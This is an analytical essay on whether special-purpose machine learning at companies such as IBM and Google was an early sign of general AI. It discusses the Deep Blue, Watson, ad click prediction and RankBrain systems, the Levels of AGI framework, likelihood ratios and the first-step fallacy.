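# Whether special-purpose machine learning inside a large company is an early sign of general AI

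## What counts as special-purpose, general, and an early sign

By 2016 the largest internet companies relied on machine learning, software that works out its own rules from examples, to rank search results, choose adverts, recommend purchases and plan trips. Each of these systems did one job. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying the company was applying machine learning across all its products. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, was still hypothetical, and the council saw a "broad chasm" between it and the systems then in use.

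Suppose an outside observer in 2016 learns that a company uses machine learning in its search engine, adverts and maps. Whether this makes it more likely that the company is building general AI, and by how much, depends on what "general" means and what would carry over from the adverts to the general system. It also depends on how many other companies did the same without going on to build general AI.

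### Machine learning, from spam filters to language models

Programmers could write a spam filter's rules by hand, as they did for the older "expert systems". With machine learning, engineers instead collect a large set of past messages, each labeled spam or not spam. They choose a model, a mathematical formula with adjustable numbers (parameters) that turns a message into a verdict. The National Science and Technology Council compares the model to a box with knobs on the front. Training adjusts the knobs automatically, in many small steps, until the verdicts match the labels as closely as possible. The engineers hold back some of the messages to check afterwards that the filter also works on mail it has never processed.

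Nothing in this procedure is specific to spam. The same steps produce a fraud detector if the messages are replaced with past log-in attempts, labelled fraudulent or genuine. So the method was general from the start, even though everything companies made with it was narrow.

A neural network is a model made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines several numbers into one and passes the result on. In image recognition, the first layer detects simple patterns in the picture, and each later layer detects patterns among those found by the layer before it. By 2016, some networks had more than 100 layers. Deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, is also the basis of today's general-purpose models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

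Researchers track progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions or tasks on which they score AI systems. On one popular image-recognition benchmark, where people make errors about 5 percent of the time, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015. That is a large gain at labelling pictures, and it is silent on every other task. (The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and argues that benchmarks measure skill, which enough training data can buy, rather than intelligence, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his view.)

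A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the word that actually follows. The training program compares the model's prediction with that word and adjusts the parameters slightly. Users can then describe a task in plain language, or give a few worked examples, and the model attempts it without retraining.

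In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treat this last ability as the dividing line between narrow and general systems. On their account, a general model can do things its designers never envisioned, while a narrow system performs a task, or a predetermined set of tasks, for which its engineers explicitly trained it. Training one system on several tasks does not make it general, since it still works only within the set the engineers had in mind.

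### Performance and breadth

A special-purpose system is a machine-learning system that engineers build and train for one task or a small fixed set of tasks. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that handles many kinds of task without anyone rebuilding it for each. Neither term describes how well a system performs, so a general-purpose model may be worse at a task than a system built only for that task.

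*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", separates performance from generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and from the second level up the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The table shows the paper's levels with some of its examples, as of September 2023.

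| Level | Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people working through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | toxicity detectors, Siri, Alexa | none yet |
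| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | none yet |

A spam filter belongs in the narrow column, probably at Competent. It is not among the examples, but a toxicity detector is, and both sort messages into two categories. The chess engine Stockfish is in the same column at Superhuman, since no human player can match it. Stockfish is three levels above the spam filter in performance but is no more general. Much of the confusion about early signs comes from mistaking better performance on a narrow task for progress toward generality.

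General-purpose models are harder to classify because their rating depends on the level they reach on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated them Emerging overall. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called the same generation of models AGI. The two sides agreed on much of what the models could do but disagreed about whether breadth alone is enough. Morris and colleagues hold that it is not, because a model that can write code but gets it wrong too often has breadth without enough performance.

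The framework leaves open, as its authors acknowledge, which tasks make up "general" and what share of them a system must pass. The line between the columns is also less clear than the table suggests. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein, in the narrow column, but the International AI Safety Report counts its successor AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, on the grounds that people can adapt it to a variety of tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the two columns with graded levels of generality. According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected to treating generality as all or nothing, and their five levels depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Graded levels seem right for borderline systems, though two columns are enough for a spam filter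 or a chess engine.

General-purpose models have improved greatly since that table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found that leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests ranging from undergraduate law exams to graduate-level science questions. It also called their abilities "jagged" because they failed at some easier tasks, such as counting the objects in an image. By then, leading systems were strong at mathematics, one of the weaknesses that had kept the 2023 chatbots at Emerging.

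In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man tied his statement to a definition or a test. It also reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. This benchmark puts an AI system in unfamiliar interactive environments with no instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. Both scores show considerable ability to cope with new situations, but neither should be read as a measure of the model by itself, because changing only the connecting software made a difference of 37 points.

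Whether this amounts to AGI is disputed. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported the reactions of Australian specialists. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, settled on "Proto-AGI" because the public evidence did not yet show robust human-level ability across the full range of real life. Part of the difficulty is that the term's meaning "has slipped" since it left the technical literature, as Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Existing benchmarks do not settle the question because they miss part of the breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on "Levels of AGI". By the table's wording, Emerging is now too low for the leading models, but how much higher they belong depends on a task list that nobody has agreed on.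 It is safer to judge old signs against an outcome that nobody disputes, which is that general-purpose models exist and are very capable.

### Three different claims

"Levels of AGI" deliberately grades systems by what they can do, not how they work, so it can classify them but cannot show whether a narrow system contributed anything to a general one. People who call a company's advert-ranking system a step towards general AI may mean any of three things.

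People who call a special-purpose system an early sign of general AI may mean that the system itself will become general as its engineers widen it one task at a time. This claim is the easiest to check, by seeing whether the same system starts doing things outside its original task without being rebuilt. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council wrote that decades of attempts to expand narrow solutions had made little headway, and that each application seemed to need its own methods. Some critics object more broadly that success on a narrow task is not even a first step towards general intelligence.

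Or they may mean that a technique invented for adverts or translation will later help other people build general-purpose models, even if the original system never does anything new. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that the term AGI caught on around the turn of the century among researchers who thought their field had become too absorbed in single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told the magazine that the label was in effect a pejorative for everyone else's work, and that many supposedly narrow goals, such as game-playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

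The remaining possibility is that a company uses the chips, data, money and staff it gathered for a narrow product to build a general one. The International AI Safety Report estimates that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Development also takes extensive data, specialised labour and large-scale computing. A big advertising business could supply all of these resources without contributing any ideas to the general system.

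These claims also differ in who they suggest will build general AI. Commercial laboratories in 2016 regularly published their findings, so competitors could use a new technique soon after its invention. The technique therefore raised the chance that somebody would build general AI more than it raised the inventor's own chance. Money and data centres mostly stay with the company that owns them. Resources are therefore better evidence of which company will build general AI, while methods are better evidence of how close the whole field is. Arguments on the subject often fail to separate these claims. A sceptic who shows that the advert ranker never learned to write an essay has refuted the claim about the system, but not the claims about methods and resources.

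### How much a sign should move an estimate

An early sign is something observable that is more likely if general AI is being developed than if it is not. How much more likely is the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the sign in the first case, divided by the probability of seeing it in the second. The rule for using it, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is short:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

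Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 50 of 1,000 large companies will go on to build general AI. An observer who knows nothing else about a company should put its chance at 5 percent. If all 50 use machine learning in their products, and so do 855 (90 percent) of the other 950, then learning that a company uses machine learning raises the estimate to 50 out of 905, or about 5.5 percent.

By comparison, a sign that appears in 80 percent of the builders and 10 percent of the rest would appear in 40 builders and 95 others, so a company that shows it has a 40 in 135 chance, or about 30 percent, of being a builder. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19.

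Every builder in the example uses machine learning, but this is a weak sign because nearly every other company uses it too. Machine learning may be indispensable for building general AI, but so is electricity, and using electricity isn't evidence of doing so. In this example, having no machine learning rules a company out, while lacking the stronger sign only lowers the estimate from 5 percent to a little over 1 percent.

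For the observer in 2016, finding machine learning in search, adverts and maps would raise the estimate only to about 6.7 percent, even if these were three independent signs, each with the weak ratio from the example. They are not independent, because a company that uses machine learning in its search engine very probably uses it in its adverts too. The second and third discoveries therefore add almost nothing.

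Researchers suggested better signs at public workshops that year, when government officials asked them what milestones might indicate that general AI was approaching. The National Science and Technology Council recorded three kinds of answer. Some researchers would look for a single system that succeeded at broader, less structured work, such as a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others would look for one method that replaced several separate ones. A third group named specific technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which training on one task helps with another. For example, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish might then learn Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much faster.

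Three separate models for search, adverts and maps pass none of these tests. A single model running all three products would have been more interesting. A model that got better at maps because it was trained on adverts would have been even more interesting.

In 2016, nobody could measure how well such milestones predicted general AI, because no company had yet built it. This is easier to estimate in late 2026, but the estimate will be biased if it includes only the companies that now have leading general-purpose models and used machine learning throughout their older products. It also needs to include the companies that ran the same kinds of system in the same years and never built a general-purpose model.

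## IBM's Deep Blue and Watson

IBM twice built the most famous special-purpose system of its day, yet the leading general-purpose models of 2026 come from other companies. Its chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. Its question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in early 2011. Many people, at IBM and elsewhere, took these wins as signs of something much larger.

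### How Deep Blue chose a move

A chess program looks ahead by listing every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply to each of those moves, and so on, which produces a tree of possible games. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side give about 1.5 million sequences (35⁴). No computer can follow the whole tree to the end of the game, so the program stops at a certain depth and estimates how good each position there is.

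The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that adds up features of the position:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures one feature, such as the difference in material or the king's safety, and each w sets how much that feature counts. Deep Blue's function had about 8,000 features. IBM's engineers chose the features and set most of the weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters, so the kind of training that produces a spam filter played only a small part.

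The program then works backwards from the scores, assuming that each side will choose its best move. If move A allows two replies, which lead to positions scored +3 and +1, the opponent will choose the second, so A is worth +1. If the first reply to move B leads to −2, the program can drop B without looking at the other replies, because B is worth at most −2. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves a great deal of work without changing the choice of move.

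Deep Blue's main advantage was speed. IBM built 480 chips that only generated chess moves and evaluated positions, and attached them to a parallel computer with 30 nodes. Together they examined more than 100 million positions a second, enough to look about 12 half-moves ahead along most lines and much further along forcing ones. The machine also stored a library of openings and tables of solved endgames.

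Little of Deep Blue could work outside chess. Its search procedure suits any game in which two players take turns and can see the whole board, but the procedure was decades old by 1997. The evaluation function and the chips were useless even for draughts. The parallel computer was a general machine that IBM already sold, and the company later said it had applied Deep Blue's architecture to financial modelling, data mining and the simulation of molecules. IBM's experience in dividing a large calculation among many processors carried over to that work.

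### How Watson answered a clue

David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, listed "The Next Deep Blue" among its aims in his 2010 slides *Building Watson*, along with being useful to customers in law, healthcare and other fields. In a longer account with the same title, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) wrote that Deep Blue might have settled the problem of computer chess, but that winning at *Jeopardy!* would not settle question answering.

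Jeopardy! covers almost any topic, and its clues are often indirect. In a random sample of 20,000 clues, IBM's team found 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted ("country", "film", "maneuver"), and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample. Watson could look up the answer directly in an existing database for fewer than 2 percent of clues. The team therefore favoured components that could work on ordinary text about any subject.

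Given the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", Watson first analysed the grammar and looked for words that indicated the type of answer, here a person. It then searched its stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts (it had no access to the web during play) and extracted several hundred candidate answers. It generated this many because it could not recover a correct answer missed at this stage. For about 85 percent of questions, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates.

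A quick filter cut the candidates to about 100. Watson then added each candidate to the words of the clue and searched again, and more than 50 programs scored the passages it found. One passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Two scorers, one that counted shared words and one that looked for matching sequences of words, rated Ford and Nixon almost equally. A third compared the logical structure of the clue and the passage, and rated Nixon higher because he received the pardon.

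Machine learning mattered most at the last stage. The engineers ran Watson on past questions with known answers, and a training program used the results to set the weight of each score, with separate models for different classes of question. Watson combined the weighted scores into a confidence for each candidate answer, which estimated the chance that it was right. It pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the best candidate was high enough, given the state of the game.

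An early version of Watson took two hours to answer one question on a single processor, but three to five seconds when the computation was spread over 2,500 processor cores. By 2010 Watson could attempt 70 percent of the clues and get about 85 percent of those right. Past *Jeopardy!* winners, who also had to beat their rivals to the buzzer, had typically answered 40 to 50 percent of a game's clues and got 85 to 95 percent of those right. The public match took place at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown, New York, on 14 January 2011, before an audience that included IBM executives and major clients (Ferrucci 2013).

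### Did Watson's ability carry over?

Before the *Jeopardy!* match, Ferrucci and colleagues tested Watson on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research competition with plainer questions than the quiz show. An older IBM system built for TREC had scored about 33 percent there and only 13 percent on *Jeopardy!* clues. In 2008 Watson scored above 50 percent on *Jeopardy!* clues and about 35 percent on TREC questions. The team then spent a few weeks adding components from older TREC systems and retrained the final ranking on TREC questions, which raised the TREC score to more than 60 percent. When they repeated the experiment in 2010, Watson scored 51 percent before adaptation and 67 percent after.

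Watson's TREC score rose from 35 to 51 percent before anyone had adapted either version to that test, so two years of work aimed mainly at the quiz seem to have made Watson better at a different test. Deep Blue showed no similar gain in breadth. But both tests ask short factual questions whose answers appear in written sources, and people had to choose and fit the extra components. Of the 2016 milestones, Watson came closest to one method replacing several, though only within question answering.

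IBM promised much more from Watson. In a 2011 promotional video, quoted in AI researcher Andrew Ng's letter *AGI Progress Report*, the company said the system could serve "all sorts of applications in the world". One IBM executive said Watson could read all the world's healthcare texts in seconds. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses this remark as an example of a "wishful mnemonic", a human word such as "read" or "understand" that makes a program's ability sound broader than it is. Watson did process text quickly, but a doctor who has read a textbook can do more with it than retrieve and score passages.

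IBM tried hardest in medicine. In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on a software adviser for cancer doctors. IBM's support for the project ended in September 2016, and doctors never used the adviser in routine care. Late that year, auditors for the University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, reported that the hospital had spent about $62 million on the project. The auditors examined contracts and payments, and explicitly gave no opinion on whether the technology worked.

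A second product, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments and drew on the expertise of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported, citing internal IBM documents, that the product had made unsafe and incorrect recommendations and had been trained on a small number of invented cases. These documents are better evidence about the technology than the audit. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying companies with health data and related software. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The companies did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at more than $1 billion.

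Part of the reason may lie in Watson's design, which learned its weights from thousands of past questions with settled answers. *Jeopardy!* had plenty of these, but in cancer care specialists may disagree about the best treatment, and it can take years to learn how a patient fares. Much of the evidence is also in patients' notes rather than in published text. The pipeline could run on medical questions, but most of the material that had made it accurate on *Jeopardy!* had to be gathered anew for medicine.

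Watson did not become a general system, and today's general-purpose models are not based on its pipeline. They use one large neural network, while Watson used dozens of separate scorers. Chatbots that search for documents before they answer do resemble Watson's evidence stage, but this probably owes more to a shared background in question-answering research than to Watson itself. The money and publicity did not make IBM a leader later on, although it does build language models. Ng seems right that the work moved AI forward and that some people thought it represented stronger abilities than it did.

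### The first-step fallacy

Long before Watson, the Israeli philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel identified the same mistake in machine translation. He organised the field's first international conference at MIT in 1952, and later concluded that high-quality machine translation was impossible. He called the error behind the optimism "the fallacy of the first step". People see a computer do badly what no computer could do before, and assume that with patience it will come to do it well. Bar-Hillel replied that the distance from not doing something to doing it badly is usually much shorter than that from doing it badly to doing it correctly.

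Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) describes a talk that Bar-Hillel prepared for a 1967 cybernetics conference. He planned to use chess as an example, arguing that a computer's good play over the first six or seven moves does not show that it can play the rest of the game. The day before, Seymour Papert of MIT told the same audience that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt already played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel publicly admitted his mistake. He later went to MIT to play the program, and on the tenth move he deliberately made a move that experts would not recommend. The program, which had been answering within about a second, took a minute and a half to reply and made a disastrous move.

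Bar-Hillel had been right about the chess program. Its early moves had all been "by the book", and following the book doesn't help once the opponent leaves it. But the gap in chess closed thirty years later, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Bar-Hillel's argument shows that early success is poor evidence of how far away the goal is, but it doesn't show that the goal is unreachable.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this into an argument about the whole field. In 1965 he reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that most of it had striking early success on simple cases, then diminishing returns. After a program proved some theorems in elementary geometry, its author wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were still not doing so by 1965.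 Dreyfus asked whether researchers were on a continuum, where progress gets steadily harder, or had reached a discontinuity that more of the same work would not cross.

Dreyfus thought it was a discontinuity, partly because of chess. He argued that a good player first senses which part of the board matters and only then calculates particular moves. Programs could only calculate, or "count out" as he put it, and the number of possibilities would overwhelm them. Papert, who wrote a rebuttal titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), mocked another of Dreyfus's arguments, that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

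Deep Blue proved Dreyfus wrong about chess, since calculation was enough to win once the hardware was fast and the evaluation function good. But its victory supports his larger claim, because it didn't require anything like a human sense of what matters. If it had, the victory would have been evidence that general AI was closer. Instead, it showed only that chess was easier to separate from the rest of intelligence than many people had assumed.

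Dreyfus later described the first-step fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their earliest programs, so that even a trivial improvement brings them closer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing higher does bring a monkey closer to the moon, but only until it reaches the top of the tree, and skill at climbing doesn't help with building a rocket.

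Mitchell lists this as the first of four fallacies that she thinks partly explain AI's repeated cycles of optimism and disappointment. She states it as "Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence". Her three examples are Deep Blue, which a journalist said was hailed as the first step of an AI revolution; Watson, which IBM called "a first step into cognitive systems"; and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, which she says was called a "step toward general intelligence". (Her source for this last phrase dates from 2019, so it may originally have described an earlier model.) Like Dreyfus, she thinks the recurring obstacle is common sense, by which she means basic knowledge about objects, people and causes, and the ability to use it in new situations.

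### What happened to the third example

Two of Mitchell's examples have held up well, but the third, GPT-3, has not. Developers built later language models by the same basic method, with far more computing power and much further training. The best of them now do long software tasks on their own. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a distant successor of GPT-3. However one defines AGI, GPT-3 was a fairly direct step towards general-purpose models.

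The first-step fallacy is still a fallacy, because a system can improve at a task without bringing general AI closer, as Deep Blue did. But an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. One counterexample is enough to show that not every improvement is progress toward generality. Neither Dreyfus's history nor the monkey establishes the much stronger claim that no improvement on a narrow task is such progress. Mitchell's wording blurs these two claims by treating the continuum itself as the mistake, when some abilities may lie on one and others may not.

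A defender of Mitchell could reply that she was criticising an inference, and that the people who made it about GPT-3 were lucky. In 2021 nobody knew whether larger language models would keep improving or stall as earlier approaches had. The optimists about GPT-3 sounded like the optimists about Watson, and an observer who believed every such announcement since the 1950s would have been wrong nearly every time. On this view, a rule against the inference has a good record even if it fails once.

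The defender can add that developers did more than enlarge the later models. They also trained them on human judgements and on problems with checkable answers, and connected them to search engines and other software. Perhaps the progress toward general intelligence came from these additions rather than from GPT-3. The models' abilities also remain uneven, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the connecting software. So GPT-3 may have led to very capable general-purpose models without leading to general intelligence in Mitchell's sense.

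The point about inference is the stronger one. It works against people who believed in GPT-3 merely because its output was impressive, but less well against people who had looked at how the system did its tasks. By 2020, GPT-3 was visibly different from the two IBM systems. It could attempt translation, simple arithmetic and questions on many subjects from a few examples in its input, without retraining, though often badly. Engineers had to build or adapt something to give Deep Blue or Watson a new ability. GPT-3 was less accurate than special-purpose systems at many of these tasks, but it already had the breadth they lacked, and making the same kind of model larger had improved performance on many tasks at once.

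Developers made the additions to the same kind of network, so the change was unlike giving up climbing to build a rocket. The objection about common sense has also weakened. Mitchell expected deep-learning systems to break down when a situation differed from their training data, but Astra coped fairly well with the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3, even with the standard software. Her position on full human-level intelligence is still defensible, but GPT-3 is no longer a good example of the fallacy.

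## The spread of machine learning through Google's products

Google's early machine learning ran mostly out of public view, in search and advertising, and the company had no public contest like IBM's chess and quiz matches by which outsiders could judge it. Some people still suspected that Google was building general AI, mainly because its co-founder Larry Page kept saying that search would lead to it.

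In October 2000, when Google was two years old, Page told an interviewer that "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google". He reasoned that an ideal search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what each user wanted, so it could answer any question. He added that the company was "nowhere near" this (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *In 2000 Larry Page said Google was ‘nowhere near’ the ultimate search*).

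At Stanford in May 2002 he said that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", according to O'Reilly's *Google Speaks*. Computer scientists use that term for problems that can't be fully solved without general AI. Stanford eCorner's transcript of the session, *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002), records his reasoning that search means answering any question, "which means you can do basically anything". This explains why perfect search would require general AI, but it doesn't show that the search engine of 2002 was progressing towards it, because Google could rank pages by the links between them without any program that understood their content.

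In 2007 Page told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that some people at Google were trying to build AI on a large scale, and that he didn't think it was far off. He expected it to need a lot of computation rather than clever algorithms. He argued that human DNA, the "programming" of a person, takes up only about 600 megabytes when compressed, less than a modern operating system. The size of a program is a poor guide to how hard it is to find, but Page was right that AI would need a lot of computation.

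The best-known story comes from the historian of technology George Dyson, who visited Google in October 2005, while the company was scanning millions of library books. One of his hosts told him, "We are scanning them to be read by an AI." The remark led Dyson to ask, in *Turing's Cathedral* (2005), what signs a true AI might give of its existence. He suggested unusual wealth, an "unquenchable thirst" for information, storage and processing, and an effort to secure its own power supply. He suspected that the real sign would be a circle of contented, well-fed people around the machine, but said this hypothesis could not yet be tested.

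Dyson's first few signs have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because any successful search company would grow rich, collect data and build data centres, whether or not anyone there was working on general AI. The host's remark is somewhat better evidence, since few companies' engineers talked like that, but it is a single sentence from an unnamed person. Statements of intent like this one and Page's can help show who is trying to build general AI, but they are poor evidence of how close anyone is. Page went from saying "nowhere near" to saying it was not far off in seven years, without Google having built anything general.

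### What the systems in adverts and search computed

Saul Hansell of the New York Times, whom O'Reilly quotes, wrote that Google considered its advert system one of the most sophisticated AI systems ever built, able to weigh millions of variables in a fraction of a second. The system had a quite simple task, which was to work out how likely a viewer was to click on an advert, because advertisers mostly pay Google per click. An advertiser who offers $2 a click and gets clicks from 1 percent of viewers is worth $20 per thousand views. One who offers 50 cents but gets clicks from 5 percent is worth $25, so Google earns more by showing the second advert.

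Google engineers described the prediction method in a 2013 paper, *Ad Click Prediction*. It was logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that long predates the company:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here p is the estimated probability of a click. Each x records one fact about the search, the advert or the user, for example 1 if the query contains "shoes" and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is the weight training gave that fact. If the weighted sum is −4, p is about 1.8 percent. If one more favourable fact raises the sum to −3, p rises to about 4.7 percent.

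After each view, the training program compares p with what happened, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0, and shifts the weights of the facts that were present in proportion to the difference. If p is 2 percent, a click raises those weights by 0.98 of a step, and a view without a click lowers them by 0.02 of a step. The real system had billions of weights and made predictions very quickly, which was a serious engineering feat. But its only output was the chance of a click, and more training on clicks would not have enabled it to predict anything else.

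RankBrain, which Google introduced into search in 2015, came closer to dealing with meaning. *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (Clark, 2015) gave the first public account of it, based on an interview with the Google scientist Greg Corrado. About 15 percent of each day's queries were new to Google's systems, which therefore had no record of what earlier users had clicked. RankBrain turned words and phrases into vectors (lists of numbers) and used them to find familiar phrases with a similar meaning.

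In a simplified example, each word is represented by a vector of two numbers. "Sofa" is (0.9, 0.1), "couch" is (0.8, 0.2) and "giraffe" is (−0.3, 0.9). A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Sofa and couch score 0.99, while sofa and giraffe score −0.21. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers. In word2vec, a tool that Google released in 2013, a small network learns these numbers by predicting which words occur near which others, so words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

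Within months RankBrain had become the third most important of the hundreds of signals that determine the order of search results, Corrado said. Google also asked its search engineers to look at some pages and guess which one its search engine would put first. They were right 70 percent of the time and RankBrain 80 percent. The right answer was whatever Google's own technology ranked highest, so the test shows that RankBrain was good at predicting Google's rankings, not that it was better than experts at search. Corrado also made a comparison that bears more directly on users, saying that in experiments, switching RankBrain off did as much damage as forgetting to serve half of Wikipedia's pages.

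Language models also begin by turning words into vectors, so RankBrain and today's general-purpose models share a technique. Researchers had used word vectors for years before 2015, however, so RankBrain was an early application of the method rather than its source. Adding RankBrain to search took a year, starting with about five engineers and involving dozens more before the full release. According to High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google*, the search team had hesitated to use a neural network because it wanted to know why the system made its mistakes, and agreed only after engineers had built debugging tools. Corrado told Clark that machine learning "isn't just a magic syrup" to pour onto a problem. If Google had been close to a general system in 2015, a new use would presumably have needed much less work.

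### Counting the projects

The most frequently cited evidence was a chart from Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer and a founder of Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research team. Bloomberg published a version of it in December 2015. Clark (2015) reported in *Why 2015 Was a Breakthrough Year in Artificial Intelligence* that Google had gone from "sporadic usage" of deep learning in 2012 to thousands of projects. Later accounts usually give the chart's last figure as about 2,700.

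Google had counted directories, or folders, in its source code, a more modest measure than "projects" suggests. The chart in Dean's 2017 slides, *Scaling Machine Learning with TensorFlow*, is labeled "# of directories containing model description files". A model description file specifies the layers of a neural network. Corrado used a similar chart in *Lessons in practical machine intelligence*, which counted "Unique Project Directories". One team trying out ten designs might create ten folders, and a model that served the whole company might need only one.

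Other totals from the same period were far lower. In 2016 a Google manager cited "over 100 projects" in Information Age's *Google is applying machine learning to more than 100 projects*. The Week's *Google has more than 1,000 artificial intelligence projects in the works*, drawing on a Fortune story, gives a starting figure of two deep-learning projects in 2012. Google Research's *Computer Systems for Machine Learning* reports that hundreds of teams used DistBelief, the company's first shared deep-learning software, in dozens of products. These figures don't really conflict, since nobody had defined what counted as a project.

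According to High Scalability, Google Brain began by working with a few product groups, and when those groups solved problems that they previously couldn't, other groups heard about it and asked for help. Each new directory on the rising curve probably meant that a few more engineers had learned to train a network and that the shared software had become easier to use. These skills and tools are resources in the sense of the third claim about early signs, and they helped Google when it later built general-purpose models.

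Dean said machine learning had spread because very different products used the same building blocks, such as text, images and sound. Fortune's *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (2016) concluded that the separate advances were "in essence, the same breakthrough". *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), a magazine article from that December, presented Google Brain's successes as support for the old and once disreputable idea that a network that learned from experience might develop something like human flexibility.

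That argument was reasonable, and the outcome has favoured it. The milestones that researchers proposed to the American government in 2016 included a single method replacing several separate ones. But the evidence for the argument was that the same technique worked in speech, images and translation. An observer could have learned this from three or four products, and the next two thousand directories added very little.

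The count did not measure how much any one system could do. It would have risen in the same way if all 2,700 models had been as narrow as a spam filter. It could even have fallen as the models became broader, because replacing a hundred narrow models with one broad one would have left fewer directories. Facebook and Microsoft were also putting machine learning into their main products, but no comparable counts exist for them, or for heavy users of machine learning that never built a general model.

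The same slides contained a more informative sign. Near the end Dean asked "Where are we trying to go?" and answered with a single large model that would handle anything from hundreds to millions of tasks, with only a small part of the model active at a time. He listed requests people might make of such systems, including describing a video in Spanish, finding research papers and summarising them in German, and fetching a cup of tea from the kitchen. In 2017 this was only an aim, like Page's, but unlike his it came with a design that outsiders could look for. General-purpose models can now handle all the requests he listed except those that need a robot.

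### Ng's one-second rule and Hanson's forecast

Andrew Ng explained how narrow systems could find so many uses at once in the Harvard Business Review in November 2016. Ng had helped to found Google Brain and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He wrote that almost all of AI's recent progress came from systems that take an input A and quickly produce a simple response B. For example, they find the faces in a photograph, estimate the chance of repayment from a loan application, or estimate the chance that a particular user will click on an advert. His rule of thumb was that AI could probably automate, either already or soon, any mental task that takes most people under a second.

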